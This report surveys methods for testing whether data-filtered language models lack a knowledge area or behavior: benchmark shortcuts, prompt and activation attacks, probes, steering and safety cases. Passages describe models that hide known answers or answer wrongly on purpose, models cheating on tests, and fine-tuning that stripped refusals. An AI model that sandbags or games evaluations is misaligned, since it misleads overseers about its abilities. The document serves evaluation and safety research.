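Someone who knows no biology can do fairly well on WMDP-Bio, the four-option test in the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42% and adds that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. In the same paper, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, answered each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. It chose the right answer every time for 172 questions, and for 39 of those it did so even without seeing the question.

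O'Brien and colleagues looked for such questions by showing three larger models only the options. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, and the team labeled those 405 shortcut questions. The multiple-choice scores given earlier are for the other 868, the "robust" questions. The scores here come from a separate table and differ from the earlier ones by up to 0.7 points.

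| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

On the full test, both filtered models scored about 40%, lower than a person would score by always picking the longest answer. A score that high requires no knowledge of biology, so it does not show on its own that the filter left much of that knowledge in place.

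Still, the shortcut questions seem to measure some knowledge. Filtering lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points, compared with about nine on the robust questions. If models answered the shortcut questions purely from cues such as length, filtering should have made little difference.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example of how knowledge could help a model answer without seeing the question. If the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might rely on a shallow cue and pick the can because it is the only option related to drinks. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise warns that a test isn't necessarily flawed just because a model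 can answer it from the options alone. The biology team may therefore have thrown out some good questions when it dropped all 405.

*BenchMarker* separates the two cases by asking models to guess the missing question as well as pick an answer. It flags a shortcut only when they pick the right answer but guess the wrong question. Nobody seems to have applied this check to the 405 questions, and it would be an easy way to find out how many of them measure knowledge of biology.

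### Scoring each answer by itself

On the robust questions, the filtered models still scored nine or ten points above guessing, too much to attribute to luck. Part of the reason may be that the team dropped a question only if all three models could guess it, so questions that only one or two could guess stayed in. The filtered models could also compare the options. A model that rules out one wrong option on every question and guesses among the other three will score 33%, close to what the filtered models got.

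The team's other version of the test, which scores each option separately, prevents such comparisons. Long answers contain more tokens and so tend to be less probable overall, which the evaluator corrects for by averaging over the tokens:

Score of an option = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gives to each token after reading the question and the option's earlier tokens. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "All of the above" among the options. On the remaining 1,076, the filtered models fell to about chance, while the unfiltered model scored 36%.

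The drop to chance suggests that the filtered models' margin on multiple choice came mostly from comparing options. But scoring each option separately lowers every model's score. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 65% on the robust questions to 46%. Google's Gemma 3 4B fell from 52% to 36%, level with the team's unfiltered model, which it had beaten by nine points on the robust questions. A model that has learned a fact may still assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in familiar wording than to a right answer in awkward wording.

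The test is also poor at detecting partial knowledge. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing, so a filtered model with a tenth of that margin would score about 26%. An evaluator couldn't tell it from a model that knew nothing.

The probability a model gives the correct answer is a more sensitive measure than the number of questions it gets right. Suppose that probability rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%. The model has learned something, but its score doesn't change. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability of the correct answer's text because the accuracy of small models can stay near chance. The biology team's chance-level scores therefore limit how much its filtered models could have known, but don't show that the models knew nothing.

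Asking for written answers avoids both problems, because there are no options to compare and a model can use its own wording. Rathi and Radford found that their medicine-filtered models used medical words when the question contained them, but almost always wrongly. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The same models showed no major loss on non-medical requests, so they hadn't become bad at writing in general.

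### When the model may not know the format

A model that has seen few biology exams may do badly on one even if it knows the material. That is probably not why the filtered models did badly. O'Brien and colleagues gave their unfiltered and weak-filter models extra quizzes taken from the MMLU training questions, and the gap between the two did not narrow. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%.

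The gains were probably small because the models had already learned the format. The last phase of their training had included 28.6 million documents from Flan, a large collection of instructions and exercises with many multiple-choice questions. The extra quizzes even lowered both models' scores on MMLU itself by two to three points.

As a similar precaution, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models on quizzes from many subjects, all in one format, before giving them medical tests. The filtered models scored around chance on those tests. Scoring each answer separately gave similar differences between the models.

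Practice on screened quizzes can't rule out every such problem. A model that has rarely seen a technical term may not understand a question that uses it, even if it knows the fact under a plainer name. The keyword list kept most of those terms out of the practice quizzes too.

### Examples in the prompt

In few-shot prompting, the evaluator puts several solved examples before the question, as in the translation test that elicited French from GPT-2. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 biology questions with answers, none from the test set. The filtered models resisted few-shot prompting better than the unfiltered model but less well than the circuit-broken ones.

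Sixteen answers can't supply the facts for hundreds of other questions, but they can reveal patterns in how someone wrote the test, so a gain isn't necessarily a sign of hidden knowledge. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found such patterns in a quiz about invented authors. When they fine-tuned a model on some of the questions, it became significantly better at others, although facts about one invented person shouldn't help with questions about another. They used at least 100 examples and changed the model's parameters, so 16 examples in a prompt would presumably teach less. Still, it doesn't take many examples to convey a pattern as simple as "the longest answer is usually right."

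Examples can even supply a new skill, at least in a simple form. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained language models on text from before 1931, decades before Python existed. They showed the models a few Python functions and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, far less than matching models trained on the modern web. That share rose slowly as the training runs grew.

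Every correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

The date filter was imperfect, since the largest model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Some code may also have got through, but the solutions are so close to the examples that the model could have written them with little or no exposure to it. In this report's terms, simple Python was readily learnable for these models rather than suppressed.

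What a few-shot success shows therefore depends on how much of the correct answer was missing from the prompt. The examples in GPT-2's prompt couldn't have supplied its French vocabulary, but the decoder only required the model to understand what it means to reverse a step, which it could have learned from old books.

### Prompts that a computer finds

An evaluator can also have a computer search for a prompt. The program starts with a string of text, tries replacing parts of it, and keeps the changes that make correct answers more probable on a few sample questions. The result often reads as nonsense. The evaluator then puts the final string before every test question. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models resisted such strings better on average than the circuit-broken models, especially when the team scored each answer separately.

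Feng and colleagues argue that a search like this can put the answers into the prompt. Their example is an earlier attack that used a 100-token string to bring an unlearned model to about 55% on WMDP-Bio. The model had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each token could hold about 15 bits of information and the whole string about 1,500. Specifying the right option takes 2 bits per question, so the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The string was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain every answer the model got right.

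That is the most the string could have held, and it may have held less. The attackers built it using fewer than ten questions, which can't reveal the answers to the other 1,300. The search could more easily have found a general trick for multiple-choice tests.

Another result from Feng and colleagues fits that explanation. With an optimized string, the model's accuracy was 53.9% when it only had to choose a letter, but 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. If the string had uncovered the model's knowledge of biology, the written answers should have improved too. An evaluator who gets a filtered model to pick the right letters should check whether it can also write the answers before concluding that the filter failed.

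Their remedy is for evaluators to set a budget for how much information an attack may put in, and to report results in several formats. They also recommend a measure that compares the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly:

Compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 10-token prompt makes a model output a particular 60-token passage, the ratio of passage to prompt length is 6, and most of the passage must have come from the model. We can conclude little from a low ratio, because a model can have learned a fact without memorizing any one statement of it.

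### Handing the model the answer

In an open-book test, researchers deliberately give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the collection on dangerous topics. They gave each question to the models twice, once alone and once with the abstract. To avoid the longest-answer problem, they told Claude to keep the options similar in length.

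The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. To do so, they must have been able to handle the question format and enough of the vocabulary, so they most likely failed the closed-book questions because they lacked the information.

The circuit-broken models did badly even when given the abstract, but their quick recovery under fine-tuning indicates that they still had most of the knowledge. Evaluators could therefore test a model with and without the passage. A model that fails only without it is probably missing the facts, while one that fails in both cases probably has a safeguard that interferes with the whole subject. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking failed both tests, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test.

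It is debatable whether a filtered model that passes an open-book test has the ability its developer tried to remove. One can argue that it does, because the ability people worry about is giving useful answers, and the model gives them. We still consider a chemist capable of a synthesis if she has to look up the temperatures. The model can also understand a technical abstract, a skill the filter left intact.

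On the other hand, the model could answer questions equally well from a passage about a discovery made yesterday, which it didn't already know about. If reading an answer counted as having the knowledge, people would already know any subject they could read about, and no filter could remove knowledge from a model.

The team describes the questions as trivial for a nonexpert who has the abstract. If so, passing the test shows little more than careful reading. But the team's instructions to Claude asked for PhD-level questions that required "solid background knowledge" as well as the paper. If many of the questions did require it, the filtered models must have kept a fair amount of biology knowledge.

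The disagreement is partly about whether the developer is claiming that the filter kept these facts out of the model or that nobody can use the model to get help with this subject. A high score on the open-book test is compatible with the first claim but rules out the second, unless the passages themselves are hard to get.

### Models that can search the web

A model with a search tool could find the documents that a filter removed from its training data, since most of them came from the web and many are still there. A closed-book score is then a poor guide to what the product can do, so evaluators should also test the model with search enabled.

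O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a search tool could look for the information themselves, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact that is easy to look up, but less so for a project that involves finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers, where a model could save a novice a lot of time. However, a filtered model might search badly because it doesn't know which terms to look for. The open-book test can't show whether it would, because the test gave each model the right abstract from the start.

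Developers who keep a filtered model on their own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. Everyone else would get a model without those facts. Developers who release a model for download can't limit access this way, since anyone can connect it to a search engine or paste in a paper.

### Dispositions that a prompt can describe

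A prompt can convey a disposition in much less text than it needs to convey knowledge of a subject. An abstract on virology covers one narrow finding, but "answer like a shopkeeper who despises his customers" is enough to get insults from most models trained on a few novels. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove the text that teaches a model what those words mean, as well as examples of the conduct.

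If a model is rude when a prompt tells it to be, that is weak evidence that it had a suppressed tendency to be rude. It shows that the model understands rudeness and follows instructions. But if the developer has promised that the model can't produce abuse, the response is a clear counterexample, whatever the model would do unprompted.

Examples work much as a description does, and filtering may make them more effective, as it did for the toxicity-filtered model that complied with harmful requests. The amount of prompting needed to produce rudeness is a fairer test of the tendency. An evaluator could give the filtered model and its matched unfiltered model no examples of rudeness, then one, then four, then sixteen, and count the rude replies to new users each time. If the filtered model is polite with no examples but as rude as the unfiltered model after one, the filter changed little beyond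 the default behavior.

A prompt that fails to elicit rudeness would be more surprising than one that fails to elicit knowledge of biology. If a model stays polite even after a full description and sixteen examples, it probably doesn't lack the knowledge, because ordinary text often shows people being unpleasant to each other. The evaluator should first check whether later training taught the model to refuse, and whether it can imitate a harmless manner, such as that of a bored tour guide, from the same number of examples.

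## Whether an internal trace counts as a behavior

Evaluators who use prompting or fine-tuning judge a model by its outputs. With access to the model's parameters, they can also examine its activations, which sometimes contain information that doesn't appear in the outputs. A model trained on filtered data might fail every question about a subject even though its activations differ systematically between right and wrong answers.

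Finding an internal trace could support any of three claims. The weakest is that someone can read the information from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the output. The strongest is that the model can perform the behavior. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't establish a stronger one. A model's activations may show clearly that a sentence is about heart surgery, and this may affect which words the model writes next, even if the model can't describe any step of the operation.

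### Reading and changing activations

To train a probe, an evaluator collects texts with known labels, such as "toxic" and "harmless", and runs each one through the model. They record the activations at one chosen place, for example in the tenth layer at the last token. This gives a list of numbers, x, for each text. The probe turns the list into a probability:

Probability of "toxic" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

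Here w contains one weight for each number in x, and w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The constant b shifts the total. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The evaluator then tests the probe on texts left out of its training, and usually repeats the process at many places in the model.

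A simpler method takes the difference between two averages:

v = average x for toxic texts − average x for harmless texts

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose x had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for toxic texts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v would be (2, 0). A new text with activations (2.8, 0.4) would score 2 × 2.8 + 0 × 0.4, or 5.6. The toxic average would score 6 and the harmless average 2, so the new text looks toxic.

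Activation steering uses the same direction to change what the model does:

New x = x + α × v

α sets the strength, and a negative α moves the activations away from toxicity. With α = −1, the activations (2.8, 0.4) become (0.8, 0.4), which score 1.6 and look harmless. The later layers then use the changed activations. If the model's output changes in the expected way, we have evidence that the model uses the direction, which we can't get from a probe alone.

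### Recognizing a subject without knowing it

A filtered model may recognize a subject that it learned almost nothing about. Rathi and Radford trained probes on the activations of their filtered and unfiltered models, using about 2 million tokens, to tell medical tokens from others. The probes were only slightly less accurate on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones. They did worse on the smaller token-filtered models, but this gap closed as the models grew.

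The same models identified bone cysts as bacteria, so the probes can't have detected much medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest that they detected something closer to the difference between tokens the model had trained on and tokens it hadn't. Similarly, someone who reads no Finnish can quickly learn to pick out the Finnish sentences in an English book.

If that is right, the probes should do worse when both kinds of text are medical. The researchers tested this by training probes to tell neurology from infectious disease in text from a collection of medical research papers. The token-filtered models did substantially worse than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did about as well, perhaps because so many of its training documents contained a little medical text. The researchers ran this test only on models of 61 million parameters, the size at which token filtering had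 also hurt the simpler probe, so larger models might do better.

This could explain why the filtered models were so easy to train to refuse health questions. A model can refuse a question about an illness it doesn't understand, because it only needs to recognize that the subject is unfamiliar. But a developer would probably struggle to make such a model refuse questions about infections while answering questions about the brain.

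A trace can also come from related material that the filter left in. Maiwald and colleagues trained probes on protein models to predict which parts far apart in a protein's chain lie close together when it folds. For the three larger model sizes, removing viral proteins from the models' training data lowered the probes' accuracy on viral proteins by only 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. All proteins fold according to the same physics, so the models could presumably learn much of the information the probes used from the remaining proteins.

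A model can contain an internal trace of a behavior even if the filter was perfect. Rosati and colleagues show mathematically that a model trained only on safe data, drawn independently of the harmful data, carries no information from the specific harmful examples the filter removed. They add that the safe data can still support the harmful task. A trace in a filtered model is therefore not evidence that the filter missed something. It may show that the behavior is easy to learn because the model already has some of the parts it needs.

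### Answers that a model hides

Probes have been much more informative about models that know an answer and give a different one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a technique in which police show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. The model gets a multiple-choice question, and the probe reads the activations at the last token of each option.

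The direction comes from questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything:

w = average over questions of (x for the right option − average x for the wrong options)

The probe gives each option in a new question the score x·w and picks the option with the highest score. Dingeto compared the probe's accuracy with how often it picked the right option on questions the model didn't know.

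| Model | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy on questions the model didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models told to answer wrongly | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Password-locked Gemma 2 9B | 93% | About 30% |
| Circuit-broken Gemma 2 9B | 90% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B after unlearning with RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after unlearning with RMU | 36% | 35% |

Before unlearning, the probe's accuracy was 85% on both Gemma and Qwen. Unlearning lowered it to about its level on questions whose answers the model had never known. Accuracy fell less on a third model, Zephyr 7B, from 91% to 46%. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, the probe's accuracy on biology also fell, from 91% to 68%.

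Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger can recover it, and doesn't dispute that fine-tuning may bring some of it back. This exception matters to an evaluator who wants to know whether the model still has the knowledge, because Deeb and Roger's retraining test showed that unlearning had left most of the knowledge from pretraining in place. A probe can therefore miss knowledge that is only suppressed.

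One likely reason is that RMU disrupts the activations the probe reads. This can't be the full explanation, because circuit breaking is also designed to scramble activations, and the probe still read the circuit-broken model's answers.

A more powerful decoder may recover content that a simple probe misses. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder at each layer of unlearned models to write out the forgotten content, then tested it on content left out of its training. The paper argues that a model can fail every multiple-choice question even though a decoder can still recover the answers from its activations. But the decoder starts from part of the unlearned model and is trained further, so this is partly a fine-tuning test, and an evaluator would have to check how much the decoder learned from that training.

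Dingeto did not test filtered models, and notes that the probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had. But a direction calculated from one set of questions worked on other sets with a loss of at most five percentage points, and ten questions were enough to calculate a good one. This would be useful for filtered models, because an evaluator could find the direction using history and geography questions, then apply it to biology. The calculation would not use the biology answers, so the probe couldn't have learned them from it.

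If this probe picked out the right biology answers in a filtered model, that would be good evidence that the model had learned something about them. The evaluator would still have to rule out cues such as the length of the right option. In one of Dingeto's tests, a method that used only the text of the options found the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 82% for the probe. If the probe found nothing, the evaluator should run it on the matched unfiltered model to check that it works on biology questions at all. Even then, a failure would be weaker evidence than a success, as the unlearned models show.

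O'Brien and colleagues have released models that would suit this test. They say researchers have done little work on what deep ignorance looks like inside a model, compared with the shallow kind that comes from safeguards added after training.

### When the probe does the work

Most probes do train on the subject they test, and a probe may learn the task from its labels instead of finding an answer that the model had already worked out. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. The evaluator gives each word a random label, the same every time the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The labels mean nothing, so the second probe can do well only by memorizing which word has which label. The difference between the two probes is called selectivity:

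Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe identifies medical words with 95% accuracy. If the same kind of probe reaches 90% on random labels, the activations mostly let the probe tell words apart. If it reaches only 55% on random labels, the 95% score is more likely to reflect how the model organizes medical words.

A probe can also succeed because a large network turns its input into so many different numbers that almost any pattern becomes easy to read, whatever the network has learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated this by converting the two coordinates of points in a square into 256 numbers with a fixed random formula, then feeding those numbers to a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly,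 even though the network's parameters were random and untrained.

The researchers therefore propose three stricter tests. One reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the coordinates:

Reverse score = 1 − (variation in the activations left unexplained ÷ total variation)

In a network 1,024 units wide, training with a penalty on large parameters gave a reverse score of 0.99. The untrained network scored about 0.2, because most of the variation in its activations had no simple relation to the coordinates. Pretrained image models scored between these two. Another test checks whether the directions that vary most in the activations follow the coordinates. The last test trains a probe in one setting and tries it in another, such as pictures drawn in a different style.

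These tests are too strict to use as a pass mark for a filtered language model. In a model that handles thousands of subjects, each subject will account for little of the variation in activations, so the reverse score would be low for biology even without a filter. Kutluozen and colleagues also point out that a network may encode something faithfully along a curve, which would lower its score. Comparing scores across models would be more useful than judging a single score.

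An evaluator could compare three models with the same design: the filtered one, the matched unfiltered one, and one with random parameters. They could then calculate how much of the trace survived the filter:

Share of the trace kept = (filtered − untrained) ÷ (unfiltered − untrained)

Suppose a probe scores 60% on the untrained model, 90% on the unfiltered one and 87% on the filtered one. The filtered model kept 27 of the 30 points that training added, or 90%. We would interpret the 87% differently if the untrained model had scored 85%, because training would have added only 5 points for the filter to remove.

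Published tests of Evo 2, a model of genome sequences, show why the missing comparisons matter. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that probes could read a modest signal about some properties of the excluded viruses, although the model's predictions showed almost none. Fine-tuning on related sequences improved the predictions but barely strengthened the probes' signal. One explanation is that Evo 2 already had relevant information that its predictions didn't reflect.

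As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, which learned from ordinary text. That probe found a weaker signal, so the Evo 2 probes can't have gotten all of their signal from the labels. But Llama differs from Evo 2 in far more than the filtering, so the comparison shows only that training on genomes helped.

The signal in Evo 2 was also about as strong as the one from a protein model trained without filtering. This comparison is limited because the researchers judged the protein model by its own predictions but used a probe trained on labeled examples for Evo 2. There is no matched unfiltered Evo 2, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, so nobody knows whether its signal would have been much stronger without the filter or about the same.

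### Steering away from toxicity

The best evidence on how the amount of unwanted training data affects steering comes from toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to a quarter of the training data. They trained each version twice.

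They suspected that a model with little toxic data would have no separate direction for toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, so some directions must overlap. The researchers measured the overlap like this:

Entanglement of a concept = largest value of |v·u| for any other concept

Here v is the concept's direction and u is another concept's, both scaled to length one. The result is 0 if v is at right angles to every other concept's direction, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in training was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell sharply as its share of the data grew.

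For the larger models, the researchers trained a probe on each attention head, a unit that combines information from different tokens. They used 8,960 texts that people had labeled toxic or not, and held back a fifth to measure accuracy. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic data than in the model trained with none. But the model trained with toxic data also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and these heads matter most for steering. The researchers compared probe accuracy only at these two extremes, so the evidence for a steady trend comes only from the toy network.

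They then steered 30 heads away from toxicity and had the models continue 3,000 prompts. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Steering | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% toxic data: toxicity | 10% toxic data: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
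| None | 41.40 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 3.23 |

Without steering, toxic training data made the model more toxic. But with weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model under strong steering, and it lost less general ability. The benefit peaked at 10% toxic data. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, but were still less toxic than the steered clean model.

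This supports the idea that a model can control a behavior better if it has a clear internal representation of that behavior. It doesn't show that the clean model couldn't be toxic. That model scored 41 before steering, and steering cut its score by about half, so it must have had some usable direction for toxicity. Filtering seems to have made the direction less distinct without removing it.

Li and colleagues wanted to make models less toxic, so their results don't show how easily someone could steer the clean model toward toxicity. An evaluator could test this by adding the toxicity direction instead of subtracting it, and comparing how strong the steering must be in each model to reach the same level of toxicity. If the clean model needs only slightly stronger steering, the filter changed little beyond the model's default behavior. If it produces nonsense before insults, its representation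 of toxicity is probably too tangled with other concepts to use for steering.

### Steering toward an answer

Steering can also create an effect that has little to do with what the model knows. Dingeto took questions that Gemma 2 9B normally answered correctly and added the probe's direction to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% across 150 random directions of matched size. Steering in the direction that favors the option's letter had no effect.

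This is good evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. But the steering made Gemma give answers that contradicted its own knowledge. If an evaluator steered a filtered model toward the right answer in the same way, the model might choose it without any knowledge of the subject, because the evaluator would have supplied the choice. A comparison with random directions can't rule this out. It shows only that the particular direction matters, which would also be true of a direction that made the model pick a given answer regardless of what it knew.

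A fairer test applies the same change to every question, so the change can't indicate the right option for each one. O'Brien and colleagues did this with their biology models. They used a search to find changes to the activations at five layers that made a model answer 32 sample questions correctly, then applied the same changes while the model answered the test questions.

These attacks were surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but they failed when the researchers scored each answer separately. As with few-shot prompts, the sample answers couldn't have supplied the missing facts, so the attacks must have brought out something that helped specifically on multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the models learned general tricks for such tests, such as favoring a certain kind of option.

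The separately scored test is less sensitive to partial knowledge, so some of the gain on multiple choice could still have come from biology knowledge. An evaluator could test this by applying the same changes to questions about invented viruses, where any gain would have to come from tricks. The evaluator should also run the attack on the matched unfiltered model, to check that it can bring out biology knowledge that a model does have.

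Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to these attacks. This helps a developer who wants a safer model, but it makes it harder to learn what the filter did, since an attack might now fail because of the circuit breaking rather than the filtering.

### When reading is enough

Whether a trace counts as a behavior depends partly on what the behavior is. Some models are useful mainly for sorting or scoring things. If a probe can read a useful score from such a model, anyone with the model and the probe has that ability, even if the model's own output never shows it. A developer can't reasonably dismiss the trace as hidden, because the probe is only a small addition that runs on top of the model. This is why Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators of biological models test probes as well as fine-tuning. They also say the signal they found in Evo 2 was too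 modest to be readily exploitable.

If training the probe takes thousands of expert measurements, much of the ability comes from those measurements, whereas if ten labeled examples are enough, most of it was already in the model. An evaluator can reduce the number of labels step by step and compare how quickly the probe's accuracy falls in the filtered, unfiltered and untrained models.

Most of the harms people fear from a language model require it to do more than hold information that a probe can read. A probe that picks the right answer from four options can't write a plan, notice a mistake in it or answer a follow-up question, and somebody has to supply the options. Such a trace shows that the model has learned something relevant to the subject, which gives the evaluator a reason to try harder to elicit the behavior with prompts and fine-tuning, but it would be wrong to report the trace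 itself as a dangerous ability.

Traces of dispositions call for even more caution, because a model needs to represent bad conduct in order to recognize it. A model that can follow a novel about a blackmailer probably has activations that distinguish threats from friendly offers, and so does a model that reliably refuses to make threats. The trace is more worrying if it appears while the model is choosing what to do, although nobody has mentioned blackmail, and if weakening it changes the model's choice. To find out whether filtering reduced the tendency, an evaluator would have to look for the same trace in the matched unfiltered model, in the same situations.

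## How evaluators decide that a model cannot

An evaluator may prompt, fine-tune, steer and probe a filtered model without finding the unwanted behavior. The evaluator still needs an argument that these failed attempts show the model can't produce it. Researchers have borrowed the safety case for such arguments from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

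*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for the inability argument, which holds that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even with no safeguards. Other safety arguments hold that the safeguards will work or that the model will choose to behave well. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were relying mainly on inability arguments.

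The template deals with cyberattacks. The developer begins with a scenario, such as a person without technical skills using the model to find security holes in critical infrastructure. It then picks tasks that stand in for the scenario, such as puzzles that require retrieving a hidden string from a practice system, and measures how people of different skill levels score on them. Finally, it tests the model. If the model can't raise an unskilled person to the level of an apprentice in the easiest scenarios, the developer argues that harder scenarios are unlikely to be a concern.

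A negative result can mislead at any of these steps. The tasks may not resemble real attacks, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. *Safety Cases* (2024) also requires that the model fail even after fine-tuning on the tasks, and that the developer show that fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities. The testers must be about as good as real users at thinking of harmful strategies. The inability must also last as long as people use the model, which is hard to promise for a downloadable model because nobody can recall the copies.

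A developer who filters training data could argue from the data that a model lacks a behavior, without searching for it, but this kind of argument can fail. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* mentions the argument, with the example that GPT-2's design and training data show that it can't process audio. That conclusion holds because GPT-2 has no way to take in sound. But someone who knew only that OpenAI had removed the non-English pages could have concluded in the same way that GPT-2 knew no French, when it knew some.

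### Matching the effort to the attacker

How hard an evaluator should try to draw out a capability depends on who might misuse the model. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for an unskilled attacker. For a skilled one, they want evaluators to use the best known methods, including fine-tuning, tools such as a web browser, and software that lets the model work through a task in steps. Even then, a government might have better training data than the evaluator can get. To allow for this, they suggest setting the danger threshold low enough that a model below it wouldn't become dangerous under a somewhat better attack.

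OpenAI took a similar position when it released its gpt-oss models for download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that testing such a release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger model this way. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

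The team first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles. On one test of biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at debugging protocols.

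Overall, the fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on the company's own tests and about as well on a set of outside biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

This is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done with the model in 2025, but weak evidence about the filter. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but the model could look up the removed facts with a browser. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They conclude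 that filtering did not lead to "easy wins", though an attacker might also gain little from further pretraining on biology. Both conclusions are uncertain because o4-mini is not an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

### What a sound test contains

An evaluator should first write down exactly which behavior the model is supposed to lack. "Dangerous biology" is too vague to test, but an evaluator can test whether a model "answers these 500 questions in its own words no better than a model trained on no biology, without documents or a search tool." That wording also makes clear that the claim doesn't cover a model with a search tool. For a disposition such as blackmail, the evaluator must specify the situations and what would count as a threat.

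The evaluator then sets a budget for data, expertise and computing, because no single measure covers everything an attacker needs. The matched unfiltered model should get the same budget.

The matched unfiltered model can also serve as a positive control, but its ability is easy to detect because it learned the subject thoroughly. A filtered model may have learned only a little from documents the filter missed, and a test that finds the full ability could overlook this partial knowledge. Password-locked models have the same weakness as controls, since they hide an ability they learned well. A harder control would be a set of small models trained on filtered data with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the removed documents put back. The smallest number of restored documents at which the test detects the knowledge would show how much it can miss.

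The grading also needs a control, because an automatic grader that misses instances of a behavior makes the behavior look rarer than it is. Before the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automatic monitor to look for models cheating on its tests, it ran the monitor on cases of cheating that people had identified by hand. This gave AISI an estimate of how many cases the monitor missed, and it reported its results as lower bounds.

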